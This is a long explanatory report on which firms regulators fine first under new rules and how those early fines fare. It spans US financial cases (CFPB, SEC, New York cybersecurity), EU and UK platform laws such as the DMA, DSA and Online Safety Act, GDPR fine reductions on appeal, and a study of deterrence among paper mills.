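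Capital One agreed to refund about $140 million to two million customers, or roughly $70 each, and to pay the CFPB a $25 million penalty. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, imposed a separate $35 million penalty and ordered about $10 million in further refunds for unfair billing. These amounts add up to the $210 million total in CNNMoney's *Capital One to pay $210 million in fines, consumer refunds* (2012).

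The CFPB's examiners had found the sales tactics while inspecting the bank. Although the CFPB was new, other federal agencies had inspected large banks before it existed. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Law Enforcement* (Peterson, 2016) describes how the OCC, the Federal Reserve and other agencies divided this work before the CFPB took over consumer protection at banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets.

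Federal agencies had never routinely inspected payday lenders, mortgage brokers and other financial companies that aren't banks. The CFPB also gained the power to inspect these companies, but began using it only in January 2012, when it got its first director. For its first six months, its examiners could inspect only large banks and a few large credit unions, so any early case that came from an inspection was bound to be against a large institution.

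The CFPB still used its target's fame to warn other banks. On the day of the announcement, it said it would hold them responsible for their contractors' sales tactics. Complaints had shown that customers elsewhere had similar problems. Actions against Discover and American Express followed within three months.

That July, the bureau also sued Chance Gordon, a California lawyer it accused of charging struggling homeowners for mortgage help they never received. That case took longer to resolve, and Peterson's list dates it to February 2013. Capital One had agreed to settle before the announcement, so its case became public and ended on the same day.

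### The bureau's first 122 cases

Peterson classified all 122 enforcement actions that the CFPB announced from 2012 to 2015. The 30 cases against large banks, a quarter of the total, accounted for about 65% of the refunds and cancelled debts and 63% of the penalties. Cases against banks produced an average of about $245 million each for consumers, compared with $42 million for cases against other companies.

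Peterson reports that most of the bureau's cases in 2012 were against large banks, but three of the five bank cases were against different parts of American Express. Counting each corporate group once leaves three banks and three other targets. Of the nine cases the bureau added by mid-July 2013, eight were against companies that weren't banks. The early emphasis on banks faded quickly once other investigations had had time to finish.

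No bank contested a public case in those four years, but at least one defendant did in almost a third of the other cases. Debt-relief companies were the most likely to fight, in eight of 13 cases. This counts against the argument that regulators should avoid large firms because they can afford to contest everything. A bank has a good reason to settle because it has to deal with its examiners year after year, while a debt-relief company facing closure may have nothing to lose by fighting.

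But Peterson counts a case as contested only if a defendant hadn't settled by the time the bureau announced it, so banks may have fought hard in private and won concessions that outsiders can't see. Peterson was also an adviser to the bureau's director when he wrote the study, which may have influenced his praise for the bureau's record of never losing a case.

Inspections don't guarantee enforcement either. The bureau still had the power to inspect banks under new leadership. But its public cases fell steeply, according to a report Peterson later wrote for an advocacy group, described in Consumer Federation of America's *CFPB Law Enforcement Plummets Under Trump Administration* (2019).

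### The first fair-disclosure cases

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was more than 60 years old when it adopted Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") in 2000. The rule bans listed companies from giving important information to selected analysts or investors before they give it to the public. The SEC (2002) announced its first cases under the rule together, on 25 November 2002.

| Company | What it disclosed privately | Result |
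|---|---|---|
| Siebel Systems, software | Its chief executive gave an upbeat outlook at an invitation-only conference | Order to comply and a $250,000 fine |
| Raytheon, defence | Its finance chief steered analysts towards lower earnings forecasts by phone | Order to comply |
| Secure Computing, internet security | Its chief executive told two fund managers about a new contract | Order to comply |
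| Motorola, electronics | Its head of investor relations told analysts how far sales had fallen | Public report only |

The SEC considered publicity when timing its announcement. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Disclosure Charges Settled* cites sources who said the agency had held back the Raytheon case so it could announce several cases together and send a stronger warning. Yet the only company it fined was not one of those already in the news. Wander and Hong's *Regulation FD* (2002) notes that Motorola and Raytheon had received considerable publicity before the announcement, but Siebel and Secure Computing had not.

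The evidence of Siebel's breach was unusually clear. The company's share price rose 20% on the day of the conference, and the SEC traced some of the trading to people in the audience. Even so, the fine was only about 2% of one quarter's operating income.

The SEC's five commissioners disagreed about whom to fine and how much. Two wanted a smaller fine for Siebel or none, while a third thought Raytheon and Secure Computing should have paid too. Siebel became the first company fined under the rule by a vote of three to two, which is a good reason not to read much into a single first fine.

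Motorola's case shows how an agency can use a prominent company as a warning without penalising it. The company had announced "significant weakness" in sales and orders, but analysts underestimated how severe it was. Its head of investor relations phoned about 15 of them and told at least ten that "significant" meant 25% or more. Motorola's shares fell by more than 15% during the week of the calls. The SEC (2002) reported that it took no enforcement action because Motorola's lawyers had approved the calls in good faith. It said it would be less likely to accept that excuse from other companies, since they could now read the report.

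The SEC sued Siebel again in 2004. SEC's *Siebel Systems, Inc., Kenneth A. Goldman and Mark D. Hanson* alleges that the company's finance chief disclosed information at two private events six months after the first order. This time Siebel contested the case, and a federal judge dismissed it in 2005, criticising the SEC for picking over the exact wording of the executive's remarks. The first case had brought the agency a fine and publicity, but because it was settled, no court had tested the agency's reading of the rule.

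### Charged first, fined second

New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies took effect in March 2017, with some requirements phased in over two years. The state's Department of Financial Services brought its first case under the rule in July 2020, against First American, the country's second-largest title insurer. Title insurance protects property buyers and lenders if someone else turns out to have a claim on the property.

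The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Statement of Charges and Notice of Hearing* (2020) alleges that First American e-mailed customers links to their documents, and that anyone could open somebody else's document without a password just by changing a number in the link. More than 850 million documents could be viewed this way, many containing bank details or Social Security numbers.

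First American's security team found the flaw in December 2018. It checked ten of the exposed documents, found nothing sensitive and rated the problem as medium. Its director then entered the rating as "low" by mistake. The company fixed the flaw only after the journalist Brian Krebs wrote about it in May 2019. According to Newsday, the case originated with his article.

Seven months after charging First American, the department fined a much smaller company, Residential Mortgage Services. Its examiners had begun a routine inspection of the lender in March 2020. According to National Law Review's *First NYDFS Cybersecurity Enforcement Action Arising From a Standard Examination* (2021), they discovered that an intruder had got into an employee's e-mail account a year earlier. The account held a great deal of personal information, but the company hadn't investigated whose data was at risk or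 told anyone. It had also never properly assessed its security risks.

| | First American | Residential Mortgage Services |
|---|---|---|
| What exposed the problem | Press report, May 2019 | Routine inspection from March 2020 |
| First public step | Charges, July 2020 | Settlement, March 2021 |
| Penalty | $1 million, November 2023 | $1.5 million, March 2021 |

Clifford Chance's *DFS fines mortgage lender $1.5 million to settle violations* (2021) describes the lender's case as the department's second enforcement action but its first settlement. New York first charged an industry giant, but its first fine went to a company few people had heard of. The charges are better evidence of whom the department chose to pursue first, because the order of the fines depended on how quickly each company settled.

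First American also paid less than the lender, according to Insurance Journal (2023), even though its flaw had exposed far more data and the department had acknowledged the lender's cooperation during its inspection. The difference may reflect how hard each company bargained or how strong the evidence was on each charge.

New York could have started with an even smaller firm. The rule exempts the smallest companies from some requirements, such as encryption and yearly security tests, but they still have to report breaches and assess their risks, the two duties that Residential Mortgage Services broke.

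### New technologies and little-known companies

Financial regulators have often dealt with new technologies by applying existing law to an obscure company. In May 2015, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network fined Ripple Labs, a start-up, and one of its subsidiaries $700,000. It was the agency's first civil action against a virtual-currency exchanger. Ripple had sold its currency, XRP, without registering as a money services business, and lacked adequate controls against money laundering. The agency had explained in guidance two years earlier that such sellers had to register, so the failure to register was easy to prove. Ripple became much better known later, partly because the SEC sued it in 2020.

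That September, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) took action against Coinflip, which ran a small website for trading options on bitcoin. The company paid no fine. It agreed to stop breaking the law and accepted an order that treated bitcoin as a commodity, which brought bitcoin options and futures under the agency's authority. This is close to the kind of case that agencies favour in Posner's model, with little money at stake but a legal point the agency could reuse. A settlement doesn't bind a court, and a federal judge first accepted the CFTC's view that virtual currencies are commodities in 2018.

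The SEC's first cases over false claims about using AI, often called "AI washing", followed the same pattern. In March 2024, it fined two small investment advisers, Delphia ($225,000) and Global Predictions ($175,000). Delphia had told clients that it fed their personal data into machine-learning models to choose investments, but it had no such system. Global Predictions had wrongly advertised itself as the first regulated AI financial adviser. Both companies settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

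In both cases, the SEC only had to compare an advertisement with what the company did, not judge how well an AI system worked. Small advisers also have few systems to examine.

Later targets were somewhat larger but still not well known. In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold voice technology for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that its product removed the need for human order-takers, though most orders still needed human help. Presto paid no fine. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with misleading investors who had put in more than $42 million. They alleged that overseas workers completed purchases that Saniger had told investors the app handled with AI.

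### Size, scandal and distance

A financial regulator's first cases are too few to show what generally guides it, but researchers have studied the SEC's wider caseload. In *The SEC and the Financial Industry* (2012), the law professor Stavros Gadinis compared the agency's cases against large and small brokerage firms in 1998 and from 2005 to early 2007. In the later period, cases against large firms were more likely to name the company but no individuals. For similar violations and harm, large firms and their employees were also less likely to end up in court or be banned from the industry.

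That evidence covers only firms the SEC had already decided to pursue, so it doesn't show which firms the SEC would pursue first. But it suggests that a large firm may be easier to pursue than it looks if the regulator doesn't insist on charging its managers. Peterson found something similar at the CFPB, which charged managers of non-bank companies but struggled to hold individual bank employees accountable.

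In *Scandal Enforcement at the SEC* (2013), Stephen Choi, Anat Wiechman and Adam Pritchard studied how publicity affected the agency's investigations. In 2006, newspapers reported that many companies had backdated stock options, pretending to have granted them on an earlier day when the share price was lower, so that executives made more money. As coverage grew, the SEC shifted its investigations towards backdating and away from other accounting problems.

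The later backdating investigations also seem to have been weaker. Share prices fell less when companies disclosed the investigations, which were also less likely to target individuals and more often ended with no financial penalty. If the SEC had been responding only to the seriousness of the problem, it would probably have stopped opening such cases sooner. The study therefore supports the suspicion that regulators follow the news, though here the news was about a practice rather than a particular famous firm.

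In *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?* (2011), Simi Kedia and Shiva Rajgopal found that the SEC was more likely to investigate companies closer to its offices. Those companies were also less likely to have to correct their accounts later, so the SEC doesn't seem to have investigated them more because they behaved worse. It most likely favoured nearby cases because they take less staff time, as the choice model would predict.

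### What routine inspections change

A regulator with inspectors has a different baseline from one that relies on complaints. Suppose it supervises 20 large firms and 1,000 small ones. It inspects each large firm every year and each small one every ten years, and every inspection is equally likely to uncover a breach. That makes 120 inspections a year, 20 of them at large firms, so the first breach it finds has a 1 in 6 chance of being at a large firm, even though large firms are only about 2% of the total. This would be true even if the regulator didn't care about fame, because it decided to inspect large firms more often before it knew who had broken the rules.

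Inspections also find breaches that would never produce a complaint. Capital One's customers could see the charges on their bills, but the people whose details were in the mortgage lender's e-mail account had no way of knowing about the intruder. Alston & Bird concludes that a routine inspection may later uncover an incident a company chose not to report. This makes staying silent riskier, even for a firm too little known to attract press coverage.

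Examinations can give a company an early chance to correct itself. In 2021, SEC examiners questioned Delphia about how it claimed to use client data. Delphia admitted that it had no system for using the data that way but kept making similar claims, and the SEC fined it in 2024.

But inspectors miss problems, or see them and do nothing. First American was under New York's supervision for years while its documents were open to anyone with a web browser. Capital One's unfair billing, which the OCC penalised in 2012, went on from May 2002 to June 2011. According to critics Peterson describes, such failures happened because bank regulators cared more about keeping banks solvent than about how banks treated customers. The CFPB found its first case within a year of opening, at a bank that federal examiners had been visiting all along.

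## Who was fined first under laws written for online platforms?

The size of the first firm fined under a platform law depends heavily on which firms the law covers. The EU's Digital Markets Act applies only to a few very large companies, and its first fines went to Apple and Meta. Britain's Online Safety Act covers services of almost any size, and its regulator, Ofcom, first fined the message board 4chan and then a series of pornography sites.

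| Law | First target | Date | Amount | Breach | Could it have been a small firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Network Enforcement Act | Facebook | Jul 2019 | €2 million | Incomplete report on complaints | No |
| Australian Online Safety Act | X | Oct 2023 | A$610,500 | Incomplete answers to the regulator | Yes |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Apple and Meta | Apr 2025 | €500 million and €200 million | Restricting app developers; restricting users' choice over their data | No |
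| British Online Safety Act | 4chan | Oct 2025 | £20,000 | Ignored information requests | Yes |
| EU Digital Services Act | X | Dec 2025 | €120 million | Deceptive checkmarks; poor transparency | Not in a case brought by the Commission |

Under three of the five laws, the first penalty was for failing to report or answer properly, not for anything the platform had done to its users.

### Choosing among six giants

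The DMA is meant to stop the largest platforms from locking in customers and shutting out rivals. It applies only to "gatekeepers", companies that the European Commission designates because of their size and market influence, as Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) explains. The first company fined under it was therefore certain to be large. In September 2023 the Commission designated six gatekeepers: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance (TikTok's owner), Meta and Microsoft.

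The Commission still had to choose among the six gatekeepers. Their duties began on 7 March 2024, and 18 days later the Commission opened five investigations: two into Alphabet, two into Apple and one into Meta. It fined Apple and Meta about 13 months later, on 23 April 2025. Apple had stopped app developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. Meta had made Facebook and Instagram users choose between paying a subscription and letting it combine their personal data for advertising, with no free version that used less data.

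Both breaches were central to the law's purpose, and the facts were fairly easy to establish. Apple's restrictions were in its terms for developers, and anyone with an Instagram account could see the choice Meta offered. The dispute was mainly over what the law required. One of the Alphabet cases was harder to prove, because it concerned whether Google favoured its own services in search results. But the other, about Google's app store, closely resembled the Apple case, so ease of proof can't fully explain why Apple and Meta were fined first.

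The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover, and Apple's was less than 2% of that maximum. Apple changed its App Store terms in June 2025 and challenged the fine in court in July. In December, Meta agreed to offer a version with less personalised advertising.

Companies have a strong reason to contest a law's scope when it decides who can be fined. Reuters' *Apple loses challenges against EU rules to curb Big Tech* (2026) notes that Apple, Meta and ByteDance have all brought legal challenges over the DMA. In July 2026 the EU's General Court upheld Apple's designation as a gatekeeper for the App Store and iOS. Apple filed that case in January 2024, before the DMA's duties began and more than a year before its fine, according to Telecompaper's *EU court dismisses Apple appeals against 'gatekeeper' status*.

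### Why X came first under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how platforms deal with illegal content, advertising and risks to users. National regulators supervise most of the small platforms it covers. The European Commission mainly supervises the roughly two dozen platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services have the heaviest duties, including a yearly assessment of the risks they create.

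The Commission opened its first formal DSA investigation in December 2023, and the target was X. X had attracted attention that October, when illegal and misleading posts spread on the platform after Hamas's attack on Israel, and the Commission sent it an information request within days. A regulator guided only by the number of people affected would probably have started elsewhere, because X had roughly 100 million monthly users in the EU, less than half as many as Facebook.

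The investigation covered illegal content and the manipulation of public debate, as well as narrower questions about design and transparency. The Commission decided the narrower questions first. On 5 December 2025, after almost two years, it fined X €120 million for three breaches. X let anyone buy the blue checkmark, which had once shown that it had verified an account's owner. It also kept an inadequate public archive of its advertisements and obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports the regulators' view that the checkmarks could expose users to scams and manipulation.

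The Commission chose a prominent target in X but fined it first for the breaches that were simplest to prove. An investigator can buy a checkmark or search an advertising archive. To show that X did too little about illegal content, the Commission would have to judge what a platform of that size could reasonably have done.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposals for correcting the breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Meanwhile, X and its owner, Elon Musk, were asking the General Court to annul the 2025 decision that fined X.

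### Pressure from Washington

The US government sided with X. Less than three weeks after the fine, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had overseen the DSA, from entering the United States. In September 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to let it intervene in support of X and Musk. The department's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) calls their case the first challenge to DSA enforcement to reach that court.

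Among other objections, the department says the Commission is extending its authority to American companies that don't operate in the EU. The Commission based the fine on the worldwide turnover of either X's parent company or the whole group of businesses that Musk controls. The department also argues that this ignores the legal separation between a company and its shareholders and draws in unrelated American firms.

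The DSA caps fines at 6% of turnover, so a €120 million fine is within the limit for any group with a turnover of at least €2 billion. If the court accepts the wider definition, the limit for a later fine on X would be much higher.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied the next day that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make its own laws and was enforcing them "objectively, transparently and with a solid case".

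American critics often say that the EU singles out American firms. The first two firms fined under the DMA were both American, but this is poor evidence of bias because five of the six original gatekeepers are American. If the Commission had picked two of the six at random, the chance that both would be American would have been two in three. The critics could fairly ask whether the law itself is biased, since EU legislators knew which companies would meet the thresholds, but that question is about the DMA's design rather than how the Commission chose its cases.

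Outsiders can't easily tell how the pressure affects enforcement, because a regulator that expects a diplomatic fight might drop a case, delay it or impose a smaller fine, usually without saying so. But the threat did not stop the Commission from fining X or from opening another investigation into it the following month.

### Britain started with small services

The Online Safety Act applies to an estimated 100,000 or more services, including tiny ones and those based abroad. Its first duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025. Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

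Its first fine was for failing to answer information requests. In April 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of the risk that users would encounter illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025). 4chan didn't reply to that request or to a later one about its revenue. On 13 October Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day until it answered, for up to 60 days. Ofcom later confirmed that the daily penalty had reached its £6,000 maximum.

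4chan was well known but not large, so it doesn't count as a prominent target here. Ofcom treated it as a "small to medium" service, according to Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA*. Ofcom put Im.ge, an image-hosting site, in the same category and fined both £20,000. Im.ge had an estimated 855 monthly users in Britain, while 4chan had hundreds of thousands, but child protection organisations had found images of child sexual abuse on Im.ge.

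In another early case, Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000. The company's website used AI to make clothed people in photos appear naked, but the fine was for failing to keep children off the site, not for the images. It was fairly low partly because the company blocked British users soon after the investigation began.

Ofcom did prioritise pornography sites by user numbers when it chose which to investigate, according to its announcement of a £1.35 million fine on 8579 LLC (Ofcom, 2026). It began investigating the providers of dozens of sites days after the duty to check users' ages took effect in July 2025. Prioritising by user numbers resembles the people-affected baseline, but Ofcom did so only within one industry and among sites that seemed to lack proper checks.

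Ofcom didn't announce an investigation into the provider of Pornhub, the best-known pornography site, until September 2026 (Ofcom, 2026). Pornhub had introduced age checks when the duty began, so it was a less obvious early target than sites without them.

Many services avoided a fine by complying or by blocking British users. Ofcom (2025) reports that two file-sharing services adopted software that detects known images of child abuse, and that Ofcom took no further action against them. Four other services blocked British users, and Ofcom closed those cases. A suicide forum, the subject of Ofcom's first investigation, also blocked British users, but Ofcom kept that case open to check that the block held. Ofcom's early fines therefore fell disproportionately on services that neither complied nor blocked British users, as Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid would predict.

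Ofcom has found it easier to fine small foreign providers than to collect the money. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Ofcom's head of online safety reported 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million (Griffiths, 2026). Only two providers had paid, and they paid £135,000 between them, less than 2% of the total. At least nine of the 11 were based abroad or didn't state where they were based, according to Ofcom's figures up to June 2026.

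Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a site's payments or block it in Britain, but not just because its provider hasn't paid a fine. Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay, and they usually have British assets that Ofcom could pursue. This weakens the argument that regulators should start with ordinary firms because they are easier to beat. A regulator may easily win a case against an overseas provider that ignores it, but never collect any of the fine.

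By late 2026 Ofcom was also pursuing larger companies. On 6 October it opened an investigation into whether Meta had properly assessed the risks of illegal content and harm to children, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026). But it also continued to bring smaller cases. CaraComp's *Age Verification Laws* (2026) reports fines totalling £875,000 on four more pornography providers, the largest fine being £400,000.

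### Fines for not answering

The 4chan case shows why failing to answer a regulator so often leads to the first fine. To prove that failure, Ofcom needed only its own letter, a deadline and the absence of a proper reply. It fined 4chan for this 125 days after opening the investigation, but took 282 days to reach a decision on 4chan's safety duties in the same investigation. In March 2026 it fined 4chan another £520,000, including £450,000 for having no effective age checks.

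Ofcom often penalises both kinds of breach together.

| Provider | Date | Fine for lacking proper age checks | Fine for not answering properly or on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVS Group | Dec 2025 | £1,000,000 | £50,000 |
| 8579 LLC | Feb 2026 | £1,350,000 | £50,000 |
| Youngtek Solutions | May 2026 | £500,000 | £100,000 |
| Provider of fapello.com | Jul 2026 | £600,000 | £30,000 |
| Another pornography provider | Sep 2026 | £700,000 | £30,000 |

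Fines for not answering make up only about 6% of the total amount fined in the table. On these figures, the extra fine for silence would do little to deter a provider that expected its answers to reveal a serious breach. But silence can also increase the main fine. According to Slaughter and May, Ofcom treated the persistent failure of 4chan and AVS to engage as an important aggravating factor. *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement* (Antoniou, 2026) describes two further decisions that also required the providers to list every pornographic site they operate.

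Large firms usually answer a regulator, but their answers may be inadequate. In February 2023 Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent questions to Twitter (now X), Google, TikTok, Twitch and Discord about how they dealt with child sexual abuse material. Twitter left some answers blank, and in October the commissioner fined X A$610,500. Google, which had given some generic answers, received a formal warning. X argued that it didn't have to answer a notice addressed to Twitter, which had since merged into X. The Federal Court rejected that argument in 2024, and X lost an appeal in 2025.

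Australian law also covers small services, but the commissioner had sent this round of questions only to well-known ones, so the first penalty for a bad answer was bound to go to one of them. A financial regulator's choice of whom to inspect has a similar effect.

Telegram's case followed the same order as 4chan's. In February 2025 the Australian commissioner fined Telegram nearly A$1 million for answering questions months late. In July 2026 she sued it for allegedly failing to detect and remove terrorist videos, including footage of the 2019 Christchurch mosque shooting. The maximum penalty is A$54.6 million (AdNews, 2026, *eSafety Commissioner takes Telegram to court over pro-terror material*). The case was still before the court in November, when a judge ordered that some people's identities remain secret (Carolino, 2026, *Federal Court grants pseudonym orders in eSafety case against Telegram*).

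Germany's Federal Office of Justice issued its first fine under the Network Enforcement Act to Facebook in July 2019, charging it €2 million for publishing an incomplete report on the complaints it received. The law required social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany to remove clearly illegal posts quickly and to publish figures on complaints. Facebook reported only 1,704 complaints for the first half of 2018, far fewer than YouTube or Twitter, because it mostly counted those made through a special form that was hard to find.

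The German law was mainly meant to stop platforms from leaving illegal posts online, but the German authority did not have to decide whether Facebook had done so. The DSA replaced most of the law in 2024.

### The Grok investigations

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok, the platform's built-in AI chatbot, to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child abuse images produced and shared this way at 23,000 or more. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. It used its powers under the DSA, which are separate from the AI Office's powers over model developers.

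Part of the case looks fairly simple, because the Commission can check it by reading X's three annual risk reports. Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". X might reply that Grok is a separate service, but Vergnolle argues that every version of it is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess.

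It will be harder to show which safeguards X should have had, and this matters more because the duty to reduce serious risks is central to the DSA. The investigation was still pending in early December 2026, more than ten months after it began.

Ofcom's own investigation, opened on 12 January, has also been slow. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reports that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age. X fixed this immediately. In October Ofcom set that part of the case aside to concentrate on illegal content, without deciding whether X had broken the law. After nine months it was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional finding.

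Youngtek, which runs four adult sites, also introduced age checks, but Ofcom (2026) still fined it £500,000 for the roughly two months it had gone without them. The difference in outcome isn't clear evidence of leniency towards a powerful company, because X had age checks that failed under specific conditions, whereas Youngtek had none.

Legislators have acted before either investigation has finished. An EU ban on AI tools that create fake nude images took effect in the first week of December 2026. Australia has also given its commissioner power to order such services removed or blocked, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. Vergnolle questions whether new bans are the best response when regulators could enforce the existing rules more vigorously.

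## Do first fines survive appeal, and do they change what other firms do?

Early fines often shrink. In four well-known GDPR cases, the final fine was at least 77% lower than the first figure the regulator named, although the main findings against the company survived. As for other firms, a study of American paper mills found that violations across a state fell by about two-thirds in the year after a single fine. The evidence that fining a technology giant has a similar effect is much weaker.

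| Company | Proposed fine | Actual fine | Latest amount | Fall from first figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways | £183.39 million | £20 million | £20 million | 89% |
| Marriott | £99.2 million | £18.4 million | £18.4 million | 81% |
| Doorstep Dispensaree | £400,000 | £275,000 | £92,000 | 77% |
| Amazon | Unknown | €746 million | Nothing for now | 100% |

These cases show what can go wrong with a fine, but they are well known partly because the fines were cut so much, so they can't show how often fines survive.

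### British Airways and Marriott

When the ICO cut its fine on British Airways from £183 million to £20 million during the pandemic, Covid accounted for very little of the reduction. According to Bird & Bird's *Information Commissioner fines British Airways plc £20 million*, the ICO arrived at £30 million, then took off 20% for mitigating factors, such as better security and an offer to reimburse customers' losses, and a final £4 million under its pandemic policy. The drop from £183 million to £30 million, before either discount, made up about 94% of the total reduction.

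The ICO had based the original figure on an unpublished "Draft Internal Procedure" that tied penalties to a company's turnover, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. British Airways objected, and the fine fell sharply once the ICO stopped using the draft. Simmons & Simmons' *British Airways penalty* argues that the ICO accepted the objection and had to recalculate the fine. Mayer Brown's *British Airways Ultimately Fined £20m For Personal Data Breach* (2020) argues that the ICO rejected the airline's arguments but still recalculated without the draft.

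Marriott appears to have made the same objection, according to JD Supra's *What Might The BA And Marriott Fines Tell Us*. It probably argued that companies couldn't foresee fines based on a guide they had never seen. Faegre Drinker's *Marriott Cyberattack Fine Reduced as ICO Shifts Penalty Policy* (2020) attributes the reduction partly to the hotel chain's cooperation and other mitigating factors. Marriott didn't admit liability but didn't plan to appeal, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *ICO Fines Marriott International £18.4 Million for Security Breach* (2020).

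The British Airways fine was still large by the standards of early GDPR cases. It came to about £47 for each of the nearly 430,000 people affected, compared with about six cents per user for Knuddels.

### The pharmacy that kept appealing

Doorstep Dispensaree, the London pharmacy that received Britain's first GDPR fine, also won a reduction before the ICO's decision. The ICO proposed £400,000, according to Decision Marketing's *First UK firm hit under GDPR has fine cut by nearly 70%*, but fined the pharmacy £275,000. The pharmacy appealed, and in the First-tier Tribunal's *Doorstep Dispensaree Limited v The Information Commissioner* a judge cut the fine to £92,000 but upheld a separate order to improve how the company handled data.

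The ICO had got the number of documents wrong. The medicines regulator had seized 47 crates of papers in a search that the ICO didn't attend, and told the ICO that they held about 500,000 documents. According to Ashby's *First Fine Under UK GDPR Reduced Significantly On Appeal*, Doorstep argued that there were fewer than 75,000. The tribunal could correct the mistake because it decides such cases afresh on the evidence, rather than just asking whether the regulator acted reasonably. If Doorstep's count was right, the reduced fine came to over £1.20 per document, more than double the original 55p.

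Doorstep appealed to two higher courts and lost in both. The Upper Tribunal's *Doorstep Dispensaree Ltd v the Information Commissioner* (2023) held that a tribunal should settle disputed facts by the civil standard of proof, which is easier for a regulator to meet than the criminal one. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal held that the company has the burden of proof throughout an appeal, according to Lockley (2024), a barrister who had represented the ICO in the first appeal. The court also found that tribunals needn't start with a "blank sheet of paper", according to the ICO's *Court of Appeal rejects appeal against UK Information Commissioner’s monetary penalty notice* (2024).

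Small firms rarely fight long enough to produce a binding precedent, but this one fought for nearly five years. The ICO's fine was cut by £183,000, but the ICO gained rulings it can use against any company, however large, that later appeals a privacy fine.

### Why a court annulled Amazon's fine

In July 2021 Luxembourg's data protection authority fined Amazon for using people's data in targeted advertising without a valid legal basis. A lower court upheld the fine in March 2025, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Amazon weighs appealing record €746m fine* (2025). A year later, the Administrative Court annulled it.

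The Administrative Court agreed with the CNPD, Luxembourg's regulator, about most of the breaches. According to the CNPD (2026), the court confirmed that Amazon hadn't properly informed people and couldn't justify its advertising by "legitimate interests", a ground on which the GDPR lets companies use data without consent. But the CNPD hadn't assessed whether Amazon broke the rules deliberately or negligently.

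Secure Privacy's *Amazon's €746M GDPR fine annulled in 2026 but legitimate interest still lost* traces this requirement to a December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on the German company Deutsche Wohnen. The court held that regulators can fine a company under the GDPR only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Luxembourg's regulator had fined Amazon more than two years before that ruling, so it lost the fine under a test that the court had not yet spelled out at the time.

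Luxembourg's regulator must now analyse whether Amazon acted deliberately or negligently, and then whether to fine it at all, according to MLex's *Amazon sees Luxembourg appeals court annul €746 million GDPR fine* (2026). Later decisions need the same two steps, because an authority that goes straight from finding a breach to setting a fine risks having the fine annulled.

Negligence should be easiest to show when a rule is clear, as it was when Knuddels stored passwords in plain text. Amazon could argue that when it relied on legitimate interests, nobody had settled whether that legal basis covered its kind of advertising. The first company to face a fine under an unclear rule can often make this kind of argument. The second will find it harder, because it could have read the first decision. A regulator can also weaken the argument by publishing guidance before it fines anyone, as the US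 Treasury did before the Ripple case.

Amazon has nothing to pay for now, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon no longer has to pay its €746M GDPR fine* (2026). In May 2026 the case was back with the regulator, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Luxemburg* (2026). But the regulator had also ordered Amazon to change its practices, and the court noted that Amazon had done so before the hearing. These changes probably mattered more to Amazon's users than the fine.

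Published totals can therefore be a poor guide to how much money regulators receive. Amazon's fine alone was about a tenth of DLA Piper's January 2026 total for all GDPR fines. Fines that are not overturned can also go unpaid. Ofcom collected less than 2% of its online safety fines.

### What one fine did to other paper mills

Becker's model predicts that a fine on one firm can deter others. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) tested this on 217 large American pulp and paper mills. The mills had to report every month their discharges of two common types of water pollution, so the researchers could see violations even when no inspector had visited.

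From 1988 to 1996, regulators fined these mills 24 times for such pollution. The average fine was $48,000, and the smallest was $500. The researchers estimated each mill's chance of breaking its limits in a given month, based on whether its regulator had recently fined any mill and whether it had fined that particular one. They also accounted for inspections, the mill's size and local economic conditions.

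A fine cut the chance of a violation at mills across the state by about 64% in the following year and 27% in the year after that. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A crude comparison gave a similar result, with violation rates 62% lower in the years after a fine than in other years. The 44 formal orders and notices that regulators issued without a fine had no detectable effect.

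Issuing a fine at all seems to have mattered much more than its size. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by about 0.11%, so doubling a fine would cut them by only about another 7%.

The fines prevented few violations, because most mills obeyed their limits most of the time. The data cover 423 violations over nine years under 23 regulators, or about two per regulator per year. At that rate, a typical fine would prevent one or two violations in the next year.

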